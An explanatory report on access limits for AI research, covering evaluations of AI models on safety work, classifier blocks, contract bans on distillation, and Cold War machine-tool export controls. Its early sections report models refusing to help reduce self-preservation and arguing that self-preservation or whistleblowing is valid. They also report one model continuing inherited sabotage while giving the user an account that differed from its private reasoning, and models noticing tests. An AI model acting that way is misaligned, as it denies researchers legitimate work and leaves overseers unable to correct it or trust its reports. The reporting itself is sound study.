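The researchers built each scenario by combining a research goal with a task, such as generating training data or summarising experiments. They also varied whether the assistant was working on itself or on another model, and whether a user was present. Some goals concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report people to the authorities without good reason. Others were ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics or reducing its errors in using tools.

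The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of conversations, but they read a sample of these, and all were false alarms. In most of them, the model had done something suboptimal and given a reasonable justification.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with the research, while Opus 4.1 refused much less and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The goal of the research affected refusals most. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 were both far more willing to improve a model's mathematics than to reduce its self-preservation. Whether the assistant was working on itself made no difference to the overall refusal rate.

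Some of the models' stated reasons are easier to defend than others. The models sometimes said that an AI system should not help train itself without proper human approval, or that a change to a production model was too sweeping for them to make. A safety-minded developer might want this caution. But the models also objected to the research itself, often arguing that self-preservation was valid in some circumstances or that models should be free to blow the whistle. In those cases they were declining to help correct behaviour that their developers might well consider a fault.

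These refusals don't show how often the models would refuse ordinary work. To tempt the assistant into sabotage, the researchers had told the model playing the user to convince it that the task was against its interests. This sometimes distorted even harmless tasks, as when a request to improve mathematics became one to teach models to solve pupils' homework instead of guiding the pupils. When the researchers removed this pressure from the ordinary tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

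Souly and colleagues also describe two cases in which models refused to help with their own work. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 declined to format text describing the study's scenarios because it would not assist with research on deception or harmful capabilities. In the second, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models being tested would report that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file explaining why the work was important, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even with the file. The researchers call these cases rare and anecdotal, but the cases show that such refusals occur outside simulations.

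### Newer models refuse less

UK AISI repeated the exercise in spring 2026 with 297 scenarios, this time always leaving the model to finish the task alone. Its paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, reports almost no refusals by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 and, as before, no spontaneous sabotage by any model tested.

In a new test, models took over research that an earlier assistant had already begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. When it did so after earlier reasoning about sabotage, its account to the user differed from its private reasoning 65 percent of the time. This is worse for a safety researcher than a refusal, because a refusal is obvious. When asked, all the models could tell these scenarios from real use, so they may have behaved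 differently because they suspected a test.

Anthropic runs a simpler check made up of single requests for help with code that has a clear safety application. In June it reported that Mythos 5 refused less often than any other model it had tested. Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5, possibly because of its added safeguards, but less often than all the older models.

This check counted refusals, so it would have recorded a weakened answer as help and missed the hidden limit that Fable 5 launched with. The requests also had an obvious safety purpose, whereas a researcher's typical question about a broken training script has no obvious purpose.

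The purpose a user states can strongly affect whether a model refuses a request. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026) tested models from five developers on requests that included an experiment on distress-like states in AI models. Claude never refused when the request had a clear safety motivation. It refused 15 to 17 percent of the time when the research purpose was vague or unstated, and 51 percent of the time when the user said the experiment was not for research. Kimi, a Chinese model, showed much the same pattern. The paper concludes that refusals were concentrated in cases where they did little harm to safety research, although its authors judged that harm themselves.

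*Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* reports that adding those words to a harmless task could make older models refuse more often. Newer models are more likely to help when told that a task is for safety research. This is much better for honest researchers, but it also means that a model's judgment offers little protection against someone willing to claim a safety purpose.

### Refusals and classifier blocks

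The low refusal rates in the institute's spring tests don't show how often Fable 5's classifier for frontier model development blocks safety research. The tests came before Anthropic introduced the classifier, which is separate from the model's own judgment. The classifier could send a request for help with an interpretability experiment to Opus even if Fable 5 would have helped.

A researcher can argue with a model that refuses, as the explanatory file for Sonnet 4.5 shows. The model may also reconsider on its own. The early Opus 4.5 sometimes considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking and did the task. A user can't persuade a classifier this way. An explanation might even make a block more likely, because the classifier also scans the files in a conversation, and a file about why someone is altering a model's training contains more of the language it flags.

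Developers usually have to change a model's training to fix its mistaken refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces some of these refusals to the standard refusal sentences in safety-training data, which models can learn to produce in response to superficial cues. To correct this, a developer has to retrain the model and check that it still refuses what it should. Anthropic's newer models refuse safety research less, but users had to wait for them.

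A developer can correct a classifier without touching the main model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules its biology classifier follows. The company says this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. That is a large improvement for users in two months, but the figure counts all fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Anthropic could presumably do the same for AI research if it knew which safety work was being caught.

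So far there are only anecdotes about how much alignment research the classifier interrupts, and they don't support an estimate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that safety researchers who were friends of its author hesitated to use Fable 5 after its launch. It names interpretability and safety-focused pretraining and post-training as areas close to the boundary. The researchers reported uncertainty rather than blocks, and the limit was still hidden at the time. One commenter was blocked from using Fable 5 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, but that paper may have had nothing to do with safety.

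### Who would get vetted access?

An obvious remedy is to exempt researchers whom the developer has vetted. Anthropic already does this in other fields, and lists controls on who may be exempt from its classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. When Fable 5 launched, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a standard programme for vetted users. OpenAI similarly gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

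Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos through the company's two verification programmes. There is no equivalent programme for AI research.

| Route (Anthropic) | Who can apply | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations in biomedical research | Mythos, with relaxed biology safeguards |
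| Cyber Verification Program | Organisations doing defensive security work, and at least some individuals | Mythos or Opus, with relaxed cybersecurity safeguards |
| AI for Science | Researchers in universities and nonprofits | Free use of standard models, with no exemption from the usage policy |
| Fellows program | Engineers and researchers whom Anthropic selects | Funding and mentoring for safety research |

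The two verification programmes are mainly designed for organisations, but individuals are not entirely excluded. Anthropic's sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, offers to notify people if their organisation may be eligible. The developer George Liu describes applying to the cybersecurity programme, after enrolling in OpenAI's, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

Anthropic has a precise definition of a scientist for a separate offer of usage credits. *Expanding support for scientists* requires a principal investigator, or someone of equivalent rank, at an academic or nonprofit research institution, who can add other laboratory members once verified. If Anthropic used the same test to exempt AI safety researchers, a doctoral student in Lausanne who studies refusals in Apertus would qualify through a professor, and the head of a nonprofit evaluation group would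 probably qualify too. An independent researcher funded by a grant would not qualify, nor would a rival company's safety team, even if its work affected a model with a billion users.

The test would also admit people the restriction is supposed to cover. A professor at the K2 Team's university could pass the check and then ask for help pretraining the next flagship model. In biology, an applicant's affiliation is fairly good evidence of the work's purpose, because reputable institutions seldom build biological weapons. But universities and companies train large language models openly and legally, and the same group may use the same code for both this and safety research, so knowing who applicants are doesn't reveal which one they are working on.

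Anthropic could instead check the project, by asking applicants which model they would alter, how much computing power they would use and who would have access to the result. An unaffiliated researcher with a small open model and a modest cloud-computing bill could then qualify easily, while a university preparing a frontier run could not. Anthropic would have to check later use against the application, which would take staff time and involve reading unpublished work by people who may be studying its competitors or criticising Anthropic itself. This still seems a better test than rank or employer, because it is based on what makes the work dangerous.

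Researchers also need different kinds of access. Someone who studies refusals in an open model needs Claude only as a programming assistant, so an exemption from the classifier would be enough. Someone who wants to measure what Claude itself could do without its refusals needs a helpful-only version, which is much riskier to share. The free credits don't cover that version, since Anthropic excludes non-public models from the programme. But Anthropic has made exceptions before. Its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* mentions special access for safety-minded researchers in selected cases since 2022, before Claude was on sale.

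The fellowship is the most practical way for someone without an institution to get access. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and its subjects include model organisms and interpretability. But fellows work with Anthropic's mentors on Anthropic's research priorities, so the programme is a poor substitute for independent access, especially for anyone who wants to test whether the company's safeguards work as it describes.

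Even a government institute can't count on access. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report based on people familiar with the matter and cited in Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute had tested earlier Claude models before release, and there was little doubt about its identity or purpose.

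## Contract terms against building competing models

A year before Anthropic introduced a classifier for frontier model development, its contracts already barred business customers from using Claude to build competing models. OpenAI and Google have similar clauses. A contract can cover things a classifier can't detect, such as what a customer does with an answer months later, but it is hard to enforce against someone whose real name the company doesn't know.

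### What the clauses cover

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to label 2,000 film reviews as positive or negative, then trains a small classifier on the labels. This is a modest form of distillation, and the classifier is very unlikely to draw customers away from Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Whether the student has broken the contract depends on the provider and sometimes on the kind of account.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit using Claude to develop products that compete with it, "including to develop or train any" machine-learning model. On a narrow reading, the reference to competing products limits the rest of the clause, so it covers only competing models. On a literal reading, training any model counts as competing, so the student is in breach. The engineer with the missing all-reduce is too, because the clause applies to any use of the service, including help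 with code. Anthropic is very unlikely to intend this, since it funds outside researchers to train models, but the wording lets the company decide whom to pursue.

The commercial version of the ban is narrower than the consumer version. *Provision record*, from the contract-tracking service ConductAtlas, reproduces it as a ban on using Claude "to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* use the same words. A teacher could therefore train a toy classifier under the school's terms, but repeating the exercise on a personal account would breach the consumer terms if they are read literally.

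OpenAI's rule depends on what a customer does with the output. Its *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "Using Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and ConductAtlas records the same restriction in OpenAI's general consumer terms. The business terms have a similar rule but allow a "Permitted Exception", which in earlier versions of those terms covered classifiers that a customer kept for its own use.

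Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar developers from using the service to develop competing models and, separately, from trying to extract or replicate Google's own models. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that the June 2026 update changed only product descriptions. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) were much broader, prohibiting use of the covered services "to develop machine learning models or related technology", which plainly included the student's classifier.

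| Terms | Version in force from | Operative words | Does it literally cover the student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer (Anthropic) | 8 October 2025 | "develop or train any" model | Yes |
| Commercial (ConductAtlas) | 17 June 2025 | "train competing AI models" | Only if the classifier competes |
| Consumer (ConductAtlas) | 1 January 2026 | "develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Only if the classifier competes |
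| Gemini API (Google) | 23 June 2026 | "develop models that compete with the Services" | Only if the classifier competes |

"Compete" is narrower than "develop or train any", but vaguer. If the student sells the classifier to cinemas, it does a job the cinemas could have paid OpenAI or Google to do. A lawyer could argue that this competes with one use of a general model, or that a film-review tool and a general chatbot are in different markets. The broad consumer wording avoids this dispute but also covers a lot of harmless work.

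### Known customers and hidden ones

The quickest remedy is to close the account. Under its terms for schools, Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rule, and it can ask customers to verify their identity and explain how they use the service. In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, citing its restrictions on competitors. OpenAI could not easily have returned under another name because, as a large American company, it has lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect.

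Closing an account has much less effect on a customer who uses a reseller. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that sell access through large networks of false accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic closed the first pool of nearly 5,000.

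Anthropic also bans customers by region and ownership. It doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. This stops a subsidiary that registers openly and has its ownership on record. But Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reached Claude through 5,380 false accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic now asks some suspicious users to prove who they are. This makes false accounts harder to open, but it doesn't help when a reseller uses a real person's stolen credentials.

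A lawsuit needs a defendant whom a court can identify and reach. Even then, the award may be small, because under the schools' terms neither side can generally recover lost profits, and damages are capped at the greater of $100 or the fees paid over the previous year. A court order to stop the breach would be more useful, and the terms also allow that. Alibaba is unusually exposed among the accused Chinese companies because, as Anthropic has pointed out to US lawmakers, it is listed in New York and operates in the United States. Lawfare considers action against named companies a more promising deterrent than partial restrictions on resale, because the grey market is profitable enough to adapt to those restrictions, but notes that such action would become entangled with the whole US-China trade relationship.

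Contracts are weakest once a model's answers have been sold to someone else. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought such transcripts for training. A buyer of transcripts may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. The clause in the commercial terms against supporting a third party's attempt to build a competing model could apply to the seller, if Anthropic can identify them.

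### The distillation accusations

The public dispute began in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed very cheap to train. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Just Security reports that the suspicion arose from activity Microsoft observed in 2024, and that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed it.

Anthropic published much more detail in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese developers.

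| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 (Anthropic) | Exchanges reported in September 2026 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
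| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count, but a hidden resale business |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count, but purchases of transcripts |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to intensity. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek about 860,000, a much smaller gap than the one between their totals. Also, not every exchange is training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Relaying the requests in this way would breach the contract and deceive Moonshot's customers even if Moonshot had saved none of them.

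To support its February accusations, Anthropic cited matching internet addresses, shared payment methods, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic said it matched the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced it to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. But Anthropic did not release the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the counts.

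TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had replied by the time it published, and Chen and Zhang (2026) got no response from Alibaba in June for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. A company with an innocent explanation for such specific claims would have had good reason to offer it, although silence isn't an admission, especially from companies that might face sanctions.

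The US government has largely supported the developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House memo of 23 April by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes its phrase "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory named StepFun and five of the seven firms Anthropic had named, and described campaigns against OpenAI, Google and xAI models as well as Claude. The agencies therefore probably had evidence beyond what Anthropic published. They were cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing only that the campaigns ran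 "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The advisory also recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. Anthropic had abandoned a similar hidden limit on AI research help three months earlier. The case for secrecy is stronger here because suspected distillers have usually left evidence in thousands of requests. But The Next Web raises the same objection on behalf of customers who are wrongly suspected.

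Chinese officials reject the accusations. The embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. The ministry's point that American companies also use distillation doesn't answer the main charge, because Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate but objects to copying its models without permission through fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

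At least one large Chinese developer, ByteDance, may have chosen not to distill rival models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance is not among the companies named in the September advisory.

None of this appears to have led to a court ruling on whether training a model on purchased answers breaches these clauses, or on what a developer could recover if it does.

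### Copying leaves a clearer trace than engineering help

Someone copying a model needs many of its answers, since each one adds only a little to the new model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt looks ordinary on its own, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow ability.

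Signs that a customer is training a competing model include coordination between supposedly unrelated accounts and requests for material that is mainly useful for training, such as written-out reasoning. An enforcer can observe both without knowing the requester's purpose. Volume is a weaker sign and proves little alone, because a company that uses Claude to sort customer emails also sends huge numbers of similar requests.

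Engineering help is useful in much smaller amounts. The engineer with the missing all-reduce needs one correct answer, and may next ask about a data loader or a failed machine. These requests vary as much as any programmer's. The September report contains good evidence that restricted parties get this help. Alibaba used Claude for research on model architecture and for its reinforcement-learning environments, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic does not say how many such requests there were. It probably noticed them because the same organisations were also distilling Claude, so it might have missed a developer that wanted only engineering help.

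Copiers can also make their traffic less distinctive. Anthropic reports that Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude, which made the traffic as varied as real use. Transcripts bought from resellers are varied in the same way, and a copier who buys them sends Claude no requests. Anthropic's research also found that a copier can gain considerable ability from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A patient copier could therefore run a smaller campaign that is harder to detect and still worthwhile.

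Better enforcement by one provider may also just shift copying to less protected models. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker protection.

### Safety as a defence of market position

Critics of Fable 5's hidden limit charged that safety gives a company cover for excluding rivals, and the same charge has come up in the distillation dispute. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic's accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder", though SenseTime was later among the accused. Fortune (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which opens AI companies to the charge that they defend their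 own output more firmly than they respected other people's.

The competition-law argument is that if a few companies sell the best general-purpose AI, and each forbids customers to use it to build a competitor, new developers must work without a tool that every other industry can use. These clauses go further than a refusal to sell to rivals because they restrict what paying customers may make, even though the same contracts generally give customers ownership of the AI's answers.

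Defenders of these terms reply that a developer need not help its rivals, and American law mostly supports them. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist generally has no duty to assist competitors, although in *Aspen Skiing* (1985) it had upheld a verdict against a company that ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival. A complainant would first have to show that the developer has market power, which is difficult while several companies sell comparable models. Barred developers also have alternatives, such as Chinese models, many of which are free to download and adapt. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 at about seven months.

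Joint action by the developers would be riskier. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, and this sharing is easy to defend as fraud prevention. If the companies agreed on which developers to refuse, their agreement would look much more like the engineers' ban, and claiming that the excluded developers were unsafe might not be an adequate defense.

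No court or competition authority appears to have ruled on the clauses themselves or opened an inquiry into them. Anthropic's commercial terms already let it approve a competing use, so it could strengthen its safety argument by publishing the safeguards a competitor would need to qualify. The terms currently contain no such standard, so having excellent safeguards gives a competitor no greater right to approval.

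## Machine tools under export control

A machine tool cuts or grinds metal into a finished part. Western governments restricted exports of advanced machine tools during the Cold War and still do, because a country that can't buy a weapon may be able to buy the machine that makes its parts. Conditions for this kind of second-order control are unusually good because a milling machine is a heavy physical object that few companies can make, whereas engineering advice from an AI model is text that anyone can copy.

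An ordinary milling machine moves a spinning cutter along three straight axes. A five-axis machine adds two rotations, and a computer called a numerical controller coordinates all five movements at once, so the cutter can follow a twisted surface such as a propeller blade. *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a study for the US Commerce Department, lists military uses that include quiet ship propellers, turbine blades and nuclear weapons. Exporters have also requested licences to sell the machines to customers who wanted to make shoe-sole moulds and cattle-insemination equipment.

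### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its allies coordinated their Cold War controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris in January 1950. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement. It had no treaty and could not punish a member that ignored its decisions. Members agreed unanimously on secret lists of restricted goods, and each government then licensed its own exporters. A member needed an exception to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc, which also required unanimity. About a dozen permanent staff ran the committee on roughly $500,000 a year.

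A member could therefore undercut the others. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because the Soviets could get similar presses from France. But CoCom refused to grant an exception, since France had never admitted to supplying comparable machines. Investigators found that French exporters had shipped theirs without asking CoCom. Cyril Bath, which had followed the rules, lost the sale, and the Soviet Union got its presses anyway.

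CoCom ended on 31 March 1994. Its members had been pressing to relax controls on machine tools and other goods, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Export Control*. They agreed to keep controlling dual-use items at each country's discretion, and in 1996 they set up a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which was no longer aimed at the former communist countries. Wassenaar members agree on a common list, but each decides which sales to license. Each country must also write changes to the list into its own law, which takes time. The United States adopted the 2008 changes in December 2009, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2008 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

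### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sales

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation looked for machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. An American spy ring had told Moscow that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. The Soviet buyers approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a company half owned by Toshiba Corporation. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, agreed to supply the numerical controllers.

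The first four machines were each two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Each had nine axes because it combined two five-axis units that shared one axis. CoCom barred the sale of milling machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc, so both companies lied to their governments. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) sets out what the companies shipped and how they described it.

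| Equipment | What it could do | What the companies told officials |
|---|---|---|
| Four Toshiba MBP-110 mills, contract of 1981, $17.4 million | Nine-axis milling of very large propellers | A different model with two axes, for an electricity utility in Leningrad |
| Kongsberg NC-2000 controllers and software | Ran the nine-axis mills | Spare parts, for use with less advanced machines |
| Four Toshiba MF mills, 1983, $10.7 million | Five-axis milling of propellers | Drilling machines |

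The deception involved the machines themselves as well as a false name on a form. According to the judgment in Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the company designed the large machines to leave Japan with a two-axis controller attached, so that they needed no licence, and the trade ministry certified this. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kongsberg employees converted the machines back in Leningrad. An inspector at the port who counted the axes under computer control might have found only two. That number determined whether the rule applied, but the buyer could change it later by replacing the controller.

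Better inspection would still have helped, since nobody noticed that the model shipped was different from the one on the export permit. The court found that Japanese officials assumed applications were truthful except in special cases. Wrubel reports that Japan's trade ministry had 34 inspectors for CoCom rules and Norway had six officials for all export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488.

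Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. Japanese officials said that Kazuo Kumagai, who managed Wako Koeki's Moscow office, demanded money in December 1985 to keep quiet and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from several clues. According to another account, they started by noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter. The court accepted that Kumagai had informed CoCom, and added that the participants then agreed to destroy documents and send the ministry a false report. The Japanese and Pentagon accounts may both be true, since a letter from a disgruntled trader would have needed confirmation.

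Even with good intelligence, the United States needed about a year to get an admission from Japan. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a declassified article by an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the United States first approached Tokyo in early or mid-1986. Japan denied the allegations. In December it rejected fuller evidence, relying on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987, and Japan did so only after American newspapers reported the story that spring.

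The criminal penalties were small. The time limit for prosecuting the export of the nine-axis machines, worth about 4.1 billion yen, had passed by the trial, so prosecutors could charge Toshiba Machine only over 12 cutter heads and some software that it had sent in the summer of 1984. The court fined the company 2 million yen, about one two-thousandth of the machines' value, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences.

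Other consequences cost the companies far more. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, and King's College London estimates that the ban cost it over $100 million in business. The chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned, although Toshiba denied knowing about the sales. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and charged its manager. In August 1988 the US Congress passed trade sanctions against the companies, over the administration's objections.

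The case was part of a longer pattern. Norwegian police found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had supplied 140 controllers to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Most went first to companies in other European countries, which attached them to their own milling equipment and re-exported them. For ten years, CoCom had failed to stop Soviet factories from getting the component that turns a large milling machine into a restricted one.

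### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

King's College London reports that estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. One Pentagon official thought that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare in response. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away, but could now hear them only from 10 miles away.

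Some of these figures came from people with a reason to make them large. The CIA analyst recalls that many Defense Department officials used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for sharp increases in submarine funding, while some in Congress used them to stoke anger about trade with Japan. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported that the company, which had a reason to make the figures small, argued that the Soviets already had French equipment for the purpose. Norwegian police gave this some support by naming the French machine-tool maker Forest Line among several European companies involved in diverting technology.

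Judging by the dates, the machines contributed to the quieting of Soviet submarines but did not start it. The Victor III, the first Soviet submarine whose quietness surprised the US Navy, entered service in 1978, but the first two nine-axis machines were not installed until late 1983. Submarine designers also have to quieten turbines, generators and the mountings that connect them to the hull, and milling machines do not do this. A smoother and better-shaped propeller reduces the low-frequency tones its blades make, which mattered more once the other noises had fallen. The machines arrived in time to help with the Akula class, which went to sea in the mid-1980s and was nearly as quiet as American submarines of the time.

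American officials were also unsure which machines had caused the damage. After learning of the second sale, they came to believe that the smaller five-axis mills made the submarine propellers and that the nine-axis mills made propellers for aircraft carriers. The Tokyo court said there was no proof that the transaction had interfered with international peace and security. This carries little weight as a technical finding, because the court was giving reasons for leniency in a case about spare parts and software.

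The sales probably helped the Soviet navy, but nobody has shown by how much. Restrictions on means generally have this difficulty. An enforcer can find an illegally exported machine on a factory floor, but measuring the harm requires knowing what the factory would have produced without it.

### A true description and a false destination

The US kept its controls after CoCom ended. In 1994, after a long review, the Commerce Department allowed the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas to export machine tools to China for building civilian airliners. The company had used the tools to make parts for the B-1 bomber. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996) found that some of them later went to a Chinese plant that built fighter aircraft and cruise missiles. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds*, the department completed an investigation in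 late 1995 and concluded that three Chinese companies had "knowingly violated" the export rules.

The licence described the machines correctly, but the control failed because it also depended on where they would be and what they would make. Officials could check this only after delivery, and they were slow to do so. GAO found that Commerce's enforcement office took six months to open a formal investigation after learning of the violations.

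An earlier GAO report, also titled *Export Controls*, had already concluded that licensing and monitoring could not ensure that dual-use exports to China were kept from sensitive users. Officials at the Commerce and State Departments acknowledged this.

### Axes, accuracy and the choice of ruler

By 2009 the US control list covered mills that could coordinate five or more axes for "contouring control", meaning that the axes move together to follow a shape. The number of axes was the only criterion. Engineers can agree on this number and officials can check it, at least if nobody has swapped the controller. The list also separately covers software that lets a controller coordinate more than four axes, which reduces the risk of a later swap.

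But the number of axes is a poor guide to how well a machine cuts. Watts and colleagues found that makers of small American five-axis machines quoted errors ranging from 3 to 35 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The rule treated all of these machines alike. For machines with three or four axes, the list already used positioning accuracy, which tracks a machine's military value more closely than the number of axes does but is much harder to define.

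The usual definition of accuracy comes from ISO 230-2, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization. A tester tells the machine to move to a series of points along one axis, repeats this several times from both directions, and records how far it misses. For each point, the tester calculates the average miss and the standard deviation, *s*, a measure of scatter. Under the 1988 edition (ISO, 1988), the tester then adds 3*s* to each average and also subtracts it. The accuracy figure is the distance between the highest and lowest results anywhere on the axis, so a lower figure means a more accurate machine. The second edition, ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (1997), uses 2*s* instead.

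This small change in the formula can affect which machines a rule covers. In the illustration below, each machine has the same scatter at every point. Accuracy is then the gap between the highest and lowest average error plus 6*s* under the old edition, or plus 4*s* under the new one. Repeatability in one direction is 4*s* under the new edition.

| Hypothetical machine | Gap between average errors | *s* | Accuracy, 1988 method | Accuracy, 1997 method | Repeatability, 1997 method |
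|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 microns | 1 micron | 8 microns | 6 microns | 4 microns |
| B | 5 microns | 0.5 microns | 8 microns | 7 microns | 2 microns |

Suppose a rule covers machines accurate to 6 microns or better. It covers neither machine under the 1988 method but covers machine A under the 1997 method, even though the machine itself has not changed.

Rule-makers can't fully correct for this by choosing a new number. If the old limit was 8 microns, it covered both A and B. A new limit of 6 would no longer cover B. Raising it to 7 would cover both, but would also bring in a machine with a gap of 1 micron and an *s* of 1.5, which scored 10 under the old method, well above the old limit. Any new limit will drop some machines or add others, because the two methods weight steady errors and random scatter differently.

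Real product descriptions vary even more. Watts and colleagues found one five-axis model whose maker listed 8 microns under ISO 230-2 and 4 microns under a Japanese standard, JIS B 6192. Under a 6-micron limit, this machine would be controlled or exempt depending on which figure the exporter submitted. The change from 3*s* to 2*s* can't fully explain the gap, since it lowers a figure by at most a third, from 8 to about 5.3. The maker may have tested the machine differently or quoted accuracy in only one direction. Most makers in China and other countries that needed a US licence published no accuracy figure, let alone the edition of the standard they had used.

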